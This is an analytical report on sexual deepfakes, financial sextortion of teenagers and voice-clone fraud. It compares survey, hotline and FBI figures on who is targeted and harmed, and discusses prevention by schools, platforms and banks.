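A generator that refuses to make sexual images of children can stop both adults and classmates, but it is more likely to stop classmates. A determined adult may find a model with no safeguards and run it on his own computer. The law limits how developers can test these refusals, and Britain plans to let designated authorities examine models to test them. Britain has also made it a crime to adapt or distribute models designed to produce abuse material, a measure aimed at adults who supply the tools.

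Advice about photographs of children mainly addresses the risk from strangers. British authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or share them only in private groups, and a working group has asked schools to consider removing identifiable pictures of pupils from their websites. These measures may protect children from strangers, but not from classmates.

Children can report sexual images of themselves to Report Remove, a British service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. The service works to remove or block the images, but blocking an image does little about classmates who have already seen it. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

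Schools are better placed to deal with sexual deepfakes shared by students, though many are unprepared. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, most American schools neither warn students about these images nor train staff to respond. Punishment is often severe when schools catch a student. 404 Media's *Schools are failing to protect students from non-consensual deepfakes, report shows* cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey in which 71% of teachers said that students caught sharing sexual deepfakes were referred to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days.

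Finkelhor and colleagues doubt harsh penalties work well against young offenders, though such penalties may make sense for an adult who sells images of abused children. They point to better results from education and rehabilitation, and warn that victims may keep quiet if they fear they or their friends will be punished. A girl may want the pictures deleted and the boy who made them out of her class without wanting him arrested. If she thinks telling a teacher will bring in the police, she may tell nobody, and the school will not find out which other girls he has depicted.

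## Money as a motive: sextortion and voice-clone fraud

Victims' silence also helps offenders who have never met them and only want money. Like the blackmailer who picked the reserve goalkeeper from a football club's photo, these offenders look for people who are reachable, have money, and will be too emotional to think before paying. Sextortion victims pay because they fear exposure, while victims of voice-clone fraud pay because they trust a familiar voice and often fear for the person who seems to be speaking.

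Few people meet all these conditions equally well. A 16-year-old boy is easy to reach and to frighten but has little money, while a retired woman may have savings but ignore messages from strangers. What an offender can expect to take depends on all of this together:

takings = people approached × share who pay × average payment

*Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18 in mid-2024, of whom 220 had experienced sextortion. About 111 of them had received a demand for money or something else of financial value, and 20 of those (18%) had sent something. The median payment was between A$21 and A$40. If 18% of 1,000 teenagers paid A$30 each, a blackmailer would make A$5,400. An impostor who targeted 1,000 retired people would make the same amount if just one of them paid A$5,400.

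A blackmailer who lives on small payments therefore needs many victims and has to find them himself. Blackmailers made the first contact in 91% of cases where the victim had met them only online. Sextortion was more common among teenagers who were easier to find. It had happened to 15.2% of those whose social media accounts were usually public and 10.4% of those whose accounts were usually private. The rate rose from 5% among teenagers with at most one active profile to nearly 30% among those with more than ten. Teenagers with many profiles may also take more risks in other ways, so being easy to find may explain only part of that difference.

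### Demands for money and demands for images

Young men and women in the Australian survey reported sextortion at similar rates, 10.1% and 12.1%, but blackmailers wanted different things from them. Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), an American survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, found the same pattern. Of those surveyed, 285 had received sextortion threats before turning 18.

| What the blackmailer demanded | Australia, male victims | Australia, female victims | US, male victims | US, female victims |
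|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 79% | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| More sexual images | 18% | 60% | 29% | 43% |

The Australian figures for money include gift cards and other valuables, which may explain some of the gap between the countries. Thorn also asked victims about their first experience, which for some was years earlier, when financial sextortion was less common.

These percentages can obscure how many of the people blackmailed for money are women and girls. Because the Australian sample included more female than male victims, the 34% represents about 44 women, compared with about 65 men. Women were therefore about 40% of the victims who faced a financial demand, and a similar calculation from Thorn's figures gives a little over a third. Demands for images were more lopsided, with women making up about 84% of the Australians who received one and about 70% of the Americans.

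Financial blackmail is also faster. Among the Australian victims, 62% of men were threatened within a day of first contact, compared with 37% of women. Women were younger when first blackmailed, at 14.6 on average compared with 15.4 for men, and more of them had been blackmailed more than once. A blackmailer who wants images has a reason to keep returning to the same girl, although some repeat victims may have been targeted by several offenders.

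Teenagers gave in more readily to demands for images than to demands for money. Of the roughly 96 Australians in the sample who had faced a demand for images, 34 had sent more intimate material, about twice the rate at which those facing a financial demand had sent anything of value. A girl with no bank account can still take a picture, and the blackmailer can use each picture she sends to threaten her further. Wolbers and colleagues caution that some offenders who demand images may plan to sell them, so a demand for images does not prove a sexual motive.

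Other blackmailers want contact. In the American survey, blackmailers demanded to meet 39% of female victims and 24% of male victims in person, and pressured about a fifth of each to stay in or return to a relationship. Relationship demands were nearly twice as common when the victim knew the blackmailer offline, while demands for money were more common when they had met only online.

Older victims were more likely to face a demand for money and less likely to face a demand for images. Of those first threatened between the ages of 13 and 15, 46% faced a demand for images and 18% a demand for money. Of those first threatened at 16 or 17, 26% faced a demand for images and 29% a demand for money. One possible reason is that older teenagers are more likely to have a bank card, but boys also tended to be older than girls when the threats began, which would produce some of the same difference.

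Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) found much less sextortion among children aged 9 to 17, affecting 4% of girls and 4% of boys. Demands for images were again the most common, and 16% of victims had faced a demand for money. Fewer than 50 children answered the question about demands, so the 16% figure is weak evidence that financial sextortion has become less common, especially since hotline reports are rising.

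### What hotlines and police receive

Most sextortion reports to hotlines come from boys. IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* covers 1,175 reports from 2025 in which analysts confirmed illegal images of a child. Of these, 394 involved sextortion, and boys made 98% of those reports. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026) puts sextortion at 23% of a smaller total in 2024, which works out at about 148 reports. In October 2026 the IWF announced that half-year reports had already passed the 2025 total.

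The IWF's figure combines demands for money with demands for more images, and analysts usually rely on the child to mention the threat. If girls mention threats less often, the 98% overstates the difference between boys and girls. But the boys' reports often include the blackmailer's messages, which show how he creates fear. He may send a collage of the boy's face, a sexual picture and a list of his online contacts, with text calling him a rapist or a paedophile. The boy may fear the accusation as much as the picture, and be less willing to show either to his parents.

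Young men are still at risk after they turn 18. Henry, Ray and Stevens report in *New study shows one in seven people have been victims of sextortion* that Australia's online safety regulator received more than 3,300 sextortion reports in 2025, most of them about money. Males made 86% of the reports, and men aged 18 to 24 made 42%.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 80,000 sextortion reports in 2025 (*2025 CyberTipline Report*). NCMEC (2026) classed more than 50,000 as financial, up from more than 36,000 the year before, and many of these involved teenage boys. The 500,000 figure that CBS News reported probably covers online enticement, a wider category that reached 1.4 million reports in 2025. A recent law requires companies to report enticement, so some of the growth may reflect better reporting. NCMEC knows of at least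 three dozen American teenage boys who have taken their own lives after financial sextortion.

The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Adding these to NCMEC's reports could count some cases twice, because a family may contact both organizations. ABC15's *A single message can turn into blackmail* reports that the FBI counts boys aged 14 to 17 among the targets, and that the threat sometimes comes within minutes of the picture.

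### Threats among adults in ten countries

Not all sextortion of adults comes from strangers who want money. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) surveyed 16,693 people in ten countries, and 14.5% said that someone had threatened to share intimate images of them. Younger people and LGBTQ+ people reported higher rates, and men reported slightly higher rates than women.

RMIT University's *1 in 7 adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* quotes Henry's suggestion that men may report more threats than women because scammers target young men. That probably explains some of the difference, but the most common offender in the survey was a current or former partner, and men were more likely than women to name a colleague or carer. The survey counted threats to share images, which an angry former partner may make without demanding anything, so the 14.5% of adults who reported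 a threat is a poor estimate of how many adults financial blackmailers have targeted.

In the same survey, 4.8% of respondents admitted making such a threat, and 85.2% of them had also received one. So about 4% of the adults surveyed reported both, more than a quarter of all victims. Henry suggests that some may have been retaliating. Careless respondents who answered yes to everything would also produce this overlap and inflate both rates.

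For some LGBTQ+ people, blackmailers may also threaten to expose their sexuality. In Thorn's survey, 36% of LGBTQ+ teenagers had experienced sextortion, compared with 18% of other teenagers, although only 77 LGBTQ+ teenagers took part. Blackmailers had demanded money from 18% of LGBTQ+ victims and 25% of other victims, so financial scams are unlikely to be the main reason for the higher rate.

### How many cases involve synthetic images

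Blackmailers no longer need a real nude picture, as some of the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed had found. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* notes the same about offenders who target children. It is much harder to say how common such blackmail is, because hotlines generally count sextortion and AI-generated material separately.

The highest estimate comes from Australia, where 41.4% of the teenage victims said the blackmailer had used digitally manipulated material, which could mean a sexual deepfake or a crude composite or collage like those the IWF describes. Thorn asked specifically about AI, and 13% of victims said the blackmailer had used it to make a fake nude of them. Thorn's figure is the better estimate for sexual deepfakes, but it is probably too low for today. A 20-year-old who took part in late 2024 might have been describing something from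 2018, before simple tools for making these images were widely available.

In Britain, 221 of the 1,175 confirmed reports to Report Remove in 2025 included at least some images that the child believed were fake. Depending on how many of those 221 involved sextortion, suspected fakes featured in anywhere from zero to 56% of the 394 sextortion cases. Confirmed reports with suspected fakes rose to 268 in the first half of 2026, but some of those pictures may have come from classmates who demanded nothing.

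If every image generator refused perfectly, most of the cases in Thorn's survey would still have happened. The refusals might prevent fewer than 13% of cases, because blackmailers have other ways to lie. In the survey, 23% of victims said the offender had used someone else's picture and claimed it was theirs.

Among Australian teenagers, 25.1% of those who had ever shared intimate material had experienced sextortion, compared with 6.1% of those who never had. That gap should narrow as blackmailers rely less on real pictures. Strangers have the most to gain from faking them, since a former partner may already have real pictures. Manipulated material appeared in 47% of cases where the victim had met the blackmailer only online, compared with 32% of cases where they had met in person.

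### Cloned voices and false officials

In voice-clone fraud, the person whose voice an offender copies and the person who pays may be very different ages. The offender needs a recording of the speaker and a listener who has money and a strong reason to help. For example, an offender may copy a student's voice from videos she posted and use it to take thousands from her father or grandmother, without taking anything from her. In a company, a suitable target is anyone who can approve a transfer, so the target's job matters more than their age.

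This year, the FBI published separate figures for AI in its annual internet crime report for the first time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. These figures cover voice clones as well as fake social profiles, identity documents and videos. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves about $261 million for all other AI-assisted fraud, only part of which can come from calls in a relative's voice.

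The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. SOCRadar, a security company, points out that victims often can't reliably tell whether AI produced a voice or a message. A man who paid because he heard his son crying on a bad line may never learn whether the voice was a clone, an actor or his own imagination.

Older people might be especially attractive targets for voice-clone fraud because they have had longer to save. Government impersonation, in which the caller or sender pretends to be an official, is the closest crime with data on both complaints and losses by age. It is an imperfect guide because it relies on authority rather than a familiar voice. Complaints about it nearly doubled, from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025.

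### Whether older people are the main victims

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) now receives almost 3,000 complaints a day about internet crime of all kinds, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). CyberScoop reports that people aged 60 or over filed 201,000 complaints and lost nearly $7.75 billion. For government impersonation, the FBI puts losses across all ages at $797.9 million, and SOCRadar gives the figures for older people. Subtracting SOCRadar's figures from the totals for all ages gives the figures for everyone else, including anyone who did not state an age.

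| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Aged 60 or over | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime: complaints | 201,000 | roughly 800,000 |
| All internet crime: total loss | $7.75 billion | about $13.2 billion |
| All internet crime: mean loss per complaint | about $38,600 | about $16,400 |
| Government impersonation: complaints | 8,628 | 23,796 |
| Government impersonation: total loss | $413 million | about $385 million |
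| Government impersonation: mean loss per complaint | about $47,900 | about $16,200 |

People aged 60 or over made about a fifth of all complaints, slightly less than their share of the US population, which is nearly a quarter. They filed more complaints than any other age group, but their group covers three decades or more. They made 27% of complaints about government impersonation, which is close to their share of the population.

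People aged 60 or over accounted for 37% of the money lost to all internet crime and 52% of the money lost to government impersonation. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says their reported losses grew by about 60% in a year, and compares them with the $4.6 billion lost by people in their thirties and forties. However, much of the total is unrelated to impersonation. Investment fraud alone cost people of all ages $8.6 billion.

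A mean is also a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. If nine people lose $500 each and a tenth loses $400,000, the mean is $40,450 and the median is $500. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, publishes medians from the fraud reports it receives. For several years, its data have shown that people in their twenties who report a fraud are more likely to have lost money than people in their seventies who do, but that the older group's median loss is larger. Some of the difference in how likely they are to have lost money may arise because older people more often report scams they saw through.

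The common claim is therefore only partly right. Older people lose more money when a fraud succeeds, but there is little sign that offenders defraud them more often than younger adults. Voice cloning could be an exception if offenders mainly imitate grandchildren, and the FBI's overall figures would hardly show it. If sextortion is counted as fraud, the victims are younger still.

### Interrupting the payment

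| | Sextortion for money | Voice-clone fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | Fear that friends or family will see a sexual image, real or fake | Trust in a familiar voice, and fear for the speaker |
| Typical victim | A teenage boy or young man, though women are a large minority | A relative of the person imitated, or an employee who can approve payments |
| Speed | Often a threat within a day of first contact | A call that presses for payment at once |
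| Loss | Median of A$21 to A$40 among 20 Australian teenagers who paid | Uncertain; AI-assisted fraud of all kinds averaged about $39,900 per FBI complaint |
| Point of interruption | Before the victim pays or sends more images | Before the victim transfers the money |

The FBI advises people to "Take a Beat", meaning to pause before they act. Pausing helps a grandmother who hears a clone of her grandson's voice, because she can hang up and call him on the number she already has. If he answers and is safe, she will know the call was fake. A boy targeted by sextortion, however, still has to deal with the blackmailer after he pauses. NCMEC warns that paying rarely ends the demands, but if he refuses, the blackmailer may carry out the threat.

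Report Remove can weaken that threat. When a child submits a picture, the IWF creates a digital fingerprint that participating companies can use to block copies, even if nobody has posted the picture yet. This works best when the child has a copy and the blackmailer uses one of those companies' services. It can do much less about an encrypted message to the boy's football team, and NCMEC has seen offenders move conversations to private and encrypted apps more quickly.

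Social media companies can act earlier because a blackmailer who needs many victims behaves unusually. Wolbers and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that try to contact many young people at once, or for several accounts created in quick succession on the same device. These checks would work whether the sexual pictures were real or fake, but they would do little against a former boyfriend who threatens one person from an account he has used for years.

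Banks have a better chance of stopping voice-clone fraud than sextortion. A clerk or automated check may notice when a retired customer suddenly sends $40,000 to a new account, and a delay of a few hours gives her family time to speak to her. A teenager who buys an A$30 gift card to pay a sextortionist looks like any other customer.

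## Why similar abuse injures some victims more than others

When a teenager pays a blackmailer A$30, the money is usually the smallest part of his loss. He may fear his friends' reaction far more, and how much he suffers will depend partly on who those friends are. Adults' suffering also depends partly on the people around them. Suppose an offender emails sexual deepfakes of two women to everyone at the firm where they both work. One has a permanent contract, and her husband and manager immediately take her side. The other is on probation and lives with parents who think a decent woman would never be in such a picture. The first woman may have a horrible month, while the second may lose her job and her home.

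### Why a fake picture still hurts

The harm does not come only from deception, so a victim cannot always end it by proving that the picture is fake. Lawmakers have sometimes assumed otherwise. Until 2023, the laws on image-based sexual abuse in England and Wales left out sexual deepfakes, and Flynn and colleagues report that lawmakers justified this by saying that a fake image does less harm.

The British MP Jess Asato told the BBC that it was "really difficult to see pictures of me like that". Creatives Unite's *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* explains such distress as a recalcitrant emotion, a strong feeling that clashes with what a person believes. For example, someone looking down from a tall building may be terrified even though she knows she is safe. A nudified picture is made from a real photograph and looks like the victim's own body, so she may feel exposed even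 though she knows nobody has seen her undressed.

Knowing that a video is fake doesn't fully protect its audience either. Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes can keep influencing viewers after a warning. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which people thought less of a politician they had liked after watching a fake video, even if they realised it was fake. People who already disliked the politician hardly changed their ratings. Neither study used sexual images, but if the pattern carries over to them, a victim's reputation suffers most among the people who think well of her, and a former partner knows who those people are.

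People can also shame a woman for a picture they don't believe is real. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 women, who expected that even people who knew an image was fake would blame the woman in it. A 23-year-old student called Riya was active in several student organisations when other students circulated sexual deepfakes of her. She came under pressure to resign from all the organisations, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus.

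Defamation law doesn't fit this kind of injury well. A victim who sues normally has to show that the picture would damage her reputation. According to *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, some courts may also ask whether the picture should damage it, and arguably nobody should think less of a woman for posing nude. A judge who reasoned this way could refuse to compensate someone like Riya because other people had judged her unfairly.

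### The sexual double standard

The sexual double standard is the habit of judging women more harshly than men for the same sexual behaviour. Döring and Le argue that this makes a fabricated image especially dangerous to women, because the image triggers existing forms of shaming and exclusion. One of the women in Bangladesh thought that if the victim were male, people would say, "Oh he is just a boy, let it go!"

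Döring and Le also overstate the case when they write that men face no equivalent. The friends Luca and Idris depicted faced a different stigma, about homosexuality. A straight man can answer it by showing that the picture is fake, but that doesn't help a gay man who has kept his sexuality private, because what the picture suggests about him is true. A gay man whose family already knows may not face that problem, though he could still suffer the humiliation and loss of privacy.

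Strict sexual norms can turn even mild images into serious threats. One woman told Sultana and colleagues that she and a former boyfriend had used an AI app to make videos of themselves kissing and hugging. After she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified that it would lead to divorce. A nudity filter might not flag the videos.

Such norms also make it harder for victims to explain what happened. Another interviewee said that she couldn't discuss sexual subjects with her parents, so she didn't know how she would tell them about a deepfake. These interviews are good evidence of how stigma works, but all the participants were women with some internet access in one country, so the interviews can't show how much worse off a Bangladeshi woman is than a Bangladeshi man or a woman in Denmark.

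### What men and women reported in ten countries

The best measurements of injury come from *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, by Umbach, Henry and Beard. In mid-2023 they asked 16,693 adults whether, since turning 18, anyone had taken, stolen, shared or threatened to share sexual images of them without permission, or altered a picture to make it sexual. At least one such experience was reported by 22.7% of men and 22.3% of women. Only the question about altered pictures would clearly cover deepfakes, and it would also cover images made with ordinary editing software, so most of the evidence on harm probably concerns real images.

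The researchers then asked victims about the effects of their most significant experience. About 61% reported at least one harm, most commonly damage to their mental health (33.4%). Women reported several harms more often than men.

| Harm | How many times as likely women were to report it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to mental health | 1.69 | 1.40 to 2.04 |
| Other abuse by the same offender | 2.00 | 1.42 to 2.81 |
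| Damage to intimate relationships | 1.55 | 1.14 to 2.11 |

Since there were about as many male victims as female ones, the first ratio implies that roughly 42% of female victims and 25% of male victims reported damage to their mental health. Counting a single kind of injury makes it possible to combine exposure and severity without inventing a scale:

women: 22.3% × 42% ≈ 9%

men: 22.7% × 25% ≈ 6%

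About nine in a hundred women and six in a hundred men had suffered image-based sexual abuse that damaged their mental health. The gap may be smaller for altered images, because men were about 1.4 times as likely as women to report being victims of these (9.4% compared with 6.6%). If the ratio of 1.69 also applies to altered images, the share of women injured would be about a fifth higher than the share of men. If the true ratio is 1.40, the bottom of the confidence interval, the two shares would be almost the same.

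Besides possible stigma, the victim's relationship to the offender may help explain why women reported more harm. Among female victims, 23.6% said the offender was their current partner, compared with 15.2% of male victims, while men more often named a colleague. A woman who lives with the offender may fear violence as well as embarrassment. The higher rate of other abuse in the table fits this explanation. If circumstances account for much of the gap in reported harm, a man with a violent partner may be in more danger than a woman whose image was altered by a stranger who then lost interest in her.

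Women more often felt humiliated, sad or afraid, and men more often said they were fine with what had happened or found it funny. One Australian man wrote that he and the others were "army boys who were having a laugh". The survey had no option for "no impact", but about three quarters of the 274 written answers that the researchers analysed under "other" harms described no impact, including some from women. A Dutch woman said it wasn't a problem because the man who had footage of her had kept it to himself. Her answer might change if he sent it to someone.

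LGBTQ+ victims were also 1.69 times as likely as other victims to say their physical health had suffered (19.7% versus 11.7%). These figures combine gay men with lesbian, bisexual and transgender people, so they don't show how stigma about homosexuality affects gay men in particular.

### What observers think

Surveys of the public measure how people who were not harmed judge those who were. Eaton, Scott and colleagues tested these judgments in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans in advance. Each participant saw one of six AI-generated nude images of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man, none of them a real person. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had used an app to undress the person in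 a clothed photo from their social media page and had then shared the result. Participants rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm to the victim on scales from 1 to 5.

Participants expected slightly more harm to women than to men. On average, they rated the harm of making the image at 4.17 for women and 4.04 for men, and the harm of sharing it at 4.22 and 4.07. Both gaps are about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied) or less. The participants' own gender mattered more. Women rated the harm of making an image at 4.23 and men at 3.98, regardless of who was in it.

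Eaton and colleagues had predicted that participants would blame female victims more, but they found no significant difference. This counts against a simple version of the double standard, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Participants knew that the image was fake and that the victim had only posted a clothed photo. They were also strangers answering an anonymous questionnaire, with no family reputation to protect. Even a low average level of blame can harm a victim whose picture spreads widely. If 200 people see it and 5% blame her, that is ten people, possibly including her employer.

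The victim's race made no significant difference overall, but American participants expected the making of the image to harm the Black woman less (3.78) than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). The researchers had predicted this difference, which makes it more credible, but it rests on about 115 people per image and did not extend to sharing the image. Four fifths of all participants were white. The result suggests that a Black woman in the United States may find it harder to get people to take her injury seriously, but it is not evidence that she suffers less.

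Eaton and colleagues interpret the lower ratings for men as a sign that people play down men's suffering. Participants may instead have correctly predicted that other people would treat a woman worse. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no real victims whose injuries could be compared with the ratings.

*‘It's still abuse’* (2026), a larger study by Henry and colleagues, asked 7,231 adults in the same three countries how acceptable they found different cases, each described briefly. Respondents strongly condemned the abuse. They found it less acceptable to depict an intimate partner than a celebrity, and less acceptable to distribute an image than to keep it for personal use.

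A celebrity's injury may still be serious. *What do you expect?* (2026) examines public statements by eight famous women and one non-binary person about being targeted with sexual deepfakes and the obstacles they faced in seeking redress. Its full title quotes the dismissive reply "You're part of the internet". People may consider it worse to betray a partner than to depict a stranger. That is a reasonable view of the offender's conduct, but it doesn't show how the person depicted feels.

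Many deepfakes put one woman's face on the body of another, often a sex worker. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims* tested how 321 adults judged these two kinds of victim. The participants considered the cases equally criminal, but the blame they assigned and the harm they expected differed between the two. Discussions of this abuse rarely include the performers whose bodies are used, and researchers have done little to study how it affects them.

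### Why help often fails

Observers' opinions can injure victims by discouraging them from seeking help. Adair and Senn (2026) note that blame affects whether victims look for help and how well they recover. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody and 14.3% had told someone without making a formal report. Another 38.8% had reported the abuse to the police, a safety agency, a website or a search engine, and the rest preferred not to answer. For every action on the researchers' list, more of the victims who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful.

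Victims sometimes doubt whether they deserve help. Page, one of the women in the Australian interviews, didn't think her case was serious enough and felt the police wouldn't care. Talia said the absence of physical violence made her question whether the offender was really bad, because "it's not like they're bashing you". Both had absorbed the idea that abuse without physical contact is minor. But in British research reported by DIGIT, a technology news site, victims described effects like those of sexual assault. The public seemed not to appreciate this, partly because the images weren't "real".

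Victims who do report may be harmed by the process itself. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), based on interviews with 13 victims of image-based sexual abuse, describes websites' reporting systems as hostile, opaque and ineffective. Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka interviewed 12 survivors, lawyers, activists and other specialists in Mexico, and found that victims had to deal with blame, failing institutions and unreliable evidence. Riya wanted legal help but feared that a complaint would attract the press and provoke the people who had attacked her. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2026) reports that some Reddit users supported victims, while others played down the harm or were fascinated by the technology.

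Sultana and colleagues propose that a trusted third party could confirm that an image is fake, so the victim would not have to defend herself in public. This confirmation might save her job if her employer believed the image was real. It would help less if her parents already knew the image was fake and were ashamed anyway.

Rules meant to protect children can also discourage them from reporting abuse. Colm Gannon, who heads a child protection organisation, told EducationHQ that a 15-year-old will not disclose sextortion on Facebook if Australia's age limit barred him from using it. He urged parents and schools to support the victim first and not scold him about the rules.

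### Men and boys who stay silent

All these comparisons rely on people saying that they were hurt, which men may be less willing to do. A Mexican man in the ten-country survey explained that he had said and done nothing "so as not to be seen as weak". If enough men who ticked "funny" were hiding distress for the same reason, the true gap between men and women is smaller than the table shows.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the mental health of victims and non-victims without asking anyone what the abuse did to them. Umbach, Henry and Beard describe two studies that did so, with conflicting results. Ruvalcaba and Eaton found lower wellbeing among female victims than among other women, but no difference between male victims and other men. Gassó and colleagues found that men whose images someone had shared were more than five times as likely as other men to have a high level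 of psychological symptoms overall, although not depression or anxiety specifically. Female victims were more than twice as likely as other women to show general symptoms, depression and anxiety. Neither study proves that the abuse caused the symptoms, since people who were already unwell may be easier to exploit. But the second study is a good reason not to assume that male victims who don't report harm are unharmed.

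The danger is clearest in the cases of boys who killed themselves after financial sextortion. A survey of adults can't include them, and even survivors' answers would not reveal the danger if they were asked about their feelings years later. A blackmailer who threatens to ruin a boy's life within the hour creates a short, extreme risk that may pass completely once the boy tells his parents. Riya's injury developed more slowly and may affect her education and her standing for years.

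### Whether severity can be ranked

Researchers can rank groups by how severely they are harmed, but only for one kind of injury at a time. Among adult victims of image-based sexual abuse in ten countries, women were more likely than men to report damage to their mental health, a statistically significant difference. This finding can help a charity decide how much counselling to offer, but it doesn't establish that women suffer more from every form of abuse. The evidence on race, sexuality and strict sexual norms is too thin for even this limited ranking.

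An overall ranking would also require a decision about values. Suppose one kind of abuse leaves 1,000 people depressed for several months, while another leaves 999 people upset for a week and leads one person to kill himself. No survey can determine which is worse. An agency that wants to prevent deaths will rank the abuse that led to the suicide as worse, while one that wants to reduce total suffering may rank the abuse that caused months of depression as worse.

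For someone handling individual reports, the victim's circumstances are a better guide to likely injury than the victim's group. The useful details include whether the offender lives with the victim or has been violent, who has seen the image, and whether the victim has anyone safe to tell. A moderator might have time to answer only one of two reports before going home, one from an adult woman who has found an old deepfake of herself on an obscure forum and one from a 16-year-old boy whose blackmailer has given him until midnight. The moderator should answer the boy, even though the average injury is greater among women.

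## Why surveys, image counts and complaints identify different victims

Moderators can choose only among people who have sent in a report. Finding other victims requires asking the public or looking for the images, and these two methods give nearly opposite results. In November 2026, Nicola Henry's team at RMIT University in Melbourne announced the results of a survey in Australia, Britain and the United States. It found that 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women said they had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse. Yet women are the great majority of the people in collections of sexual deepfakes from public websites, and of the politicians identified as victims in the parliamentary audits.

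Surveys and image counts disagreed before today's image generators existed. According to SBS's *Image abuse and what to do about it*, an earlier Australian survey of image-based abuse found that 22% of women and 23% of men had been victims. But Business Standard's *Who is affected by revenge porn*, published in 2017, reports that far more websites share images of women than of men.

### Two surveys of adults

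RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* describes the new research as a Google-funded online survey in several countries. Other papers have reported the 7,231 respondents' answers to questions about making, viewing and judging sexual deepfakes. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), the survey counted respondents as victims if, since they turned 18, someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, shared such an image, or threatened to release one. By this definition, 7% of all respondents and 7.7% of Australian respondents were victims.

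If about half the respondents were men, the survey found roughly 370 male victims and 140 female ones. In a random sample of that size, chance would shift the gap of 6.4 percentage points by only about 1.2 points either way, too little to explain the difference.

Almost 87% of the victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. Women reported more negative reactions, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. But there were so many more male victims that men may still be most of the people harmed. If women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health, as in the ten-country survey of image-based sexual abuse, men would still be about 61% of the victims who reported it.

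Umbach and colleagues also used that ten-country survey, which the polling company YouGov carried out in 2023, to measure sexual deepfakes separately, and again found more male than female victims. In total, 2.2% of respondents were victims, but only 1.2% reported that someone had made a deepfake of them. The rest reported only that someone had shared one or threatened to. Bengio and colleagues mistakenly describe all 2.2% as people whose images someone had made with AI.

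| What someone had done | Men | Women | Men's risk compared with women's (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a sexual deepfake of the respondent | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.23 times (1.39 to 3.58) |
| Threatened to share one | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.91 times (1.18 to 3.10) |
| Shared one | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.52 times (0.93 to 2.46) |

The two surveys measured different things, so the rise from 2.2% to 7% doesn't mean that the abuse tripled. Umbach and colleagues asked whether respondents had any experience of digitally altered sexual images, then whether the material was a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. They left out anyone who wasn't sure. Because they counted only videos, they would have missed a woman whose colleague had nudified her holiday photo. The surveys also covered different sets of countries, but Australia was in both, and its rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. Some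 of that rise is probably real growth, since the tools became much easier to use, but the second survey's wider definition would have raised the rate anyway.

### An invented example

Suppose a town has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 40 of the women and 100 of the men are victims of sexual deepfake abuse. Each female victim appears in 50 images on public websites. Each male victim appears in one image, which stays in a private chat. 40% of the female victims and 10% of the male victims complain.

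| What a researcher counts | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Images | 2,000 | 100 | 95% |
| Complainants | 16 | 10 | 62% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that three accurate counts can give very different pictures of the same town. A researcher who saw only the public websites would find no male victims.

Real figures can be reconciled in a similar way. If women appear in 95% of images, there are 19 images of women for every image of a man. The RMIT survey found about 2.7 male victims for every female one. For both to be right, the average female victim must appear in about 51 times as many of the counted images as the average male victim (19 × 2.7). This is plausible because most male victims may appear in none of them. If only one male victim in 20 appears in a single image on a public website, and the rest appear in none, female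 victims need to appear in an average of fewer than three images each.

A few women with thousands of images each would raise that average a lot, and surveys are unlikely to reach them. Umbach and colleagues suggest that actresses and musicians, who appear in most online deepfake videos, are less likely to answer a survey. This can't be the whole explanation, because celebrities appeared in less than half of the material in the 4chan study. That study also described how the visibility of famous victims can mislead researchers.

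### Victims who never find out

People can only report abuse they know about. Henry said in The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) that the true scale may be greater for this reason. A man who makes images for his own sexual gratification, or to practise his skills, has little reason to tell the person in them. One Danish woman in the 2023 survey wrote that "it's hard not to think" she might already be a victim without knowing it.

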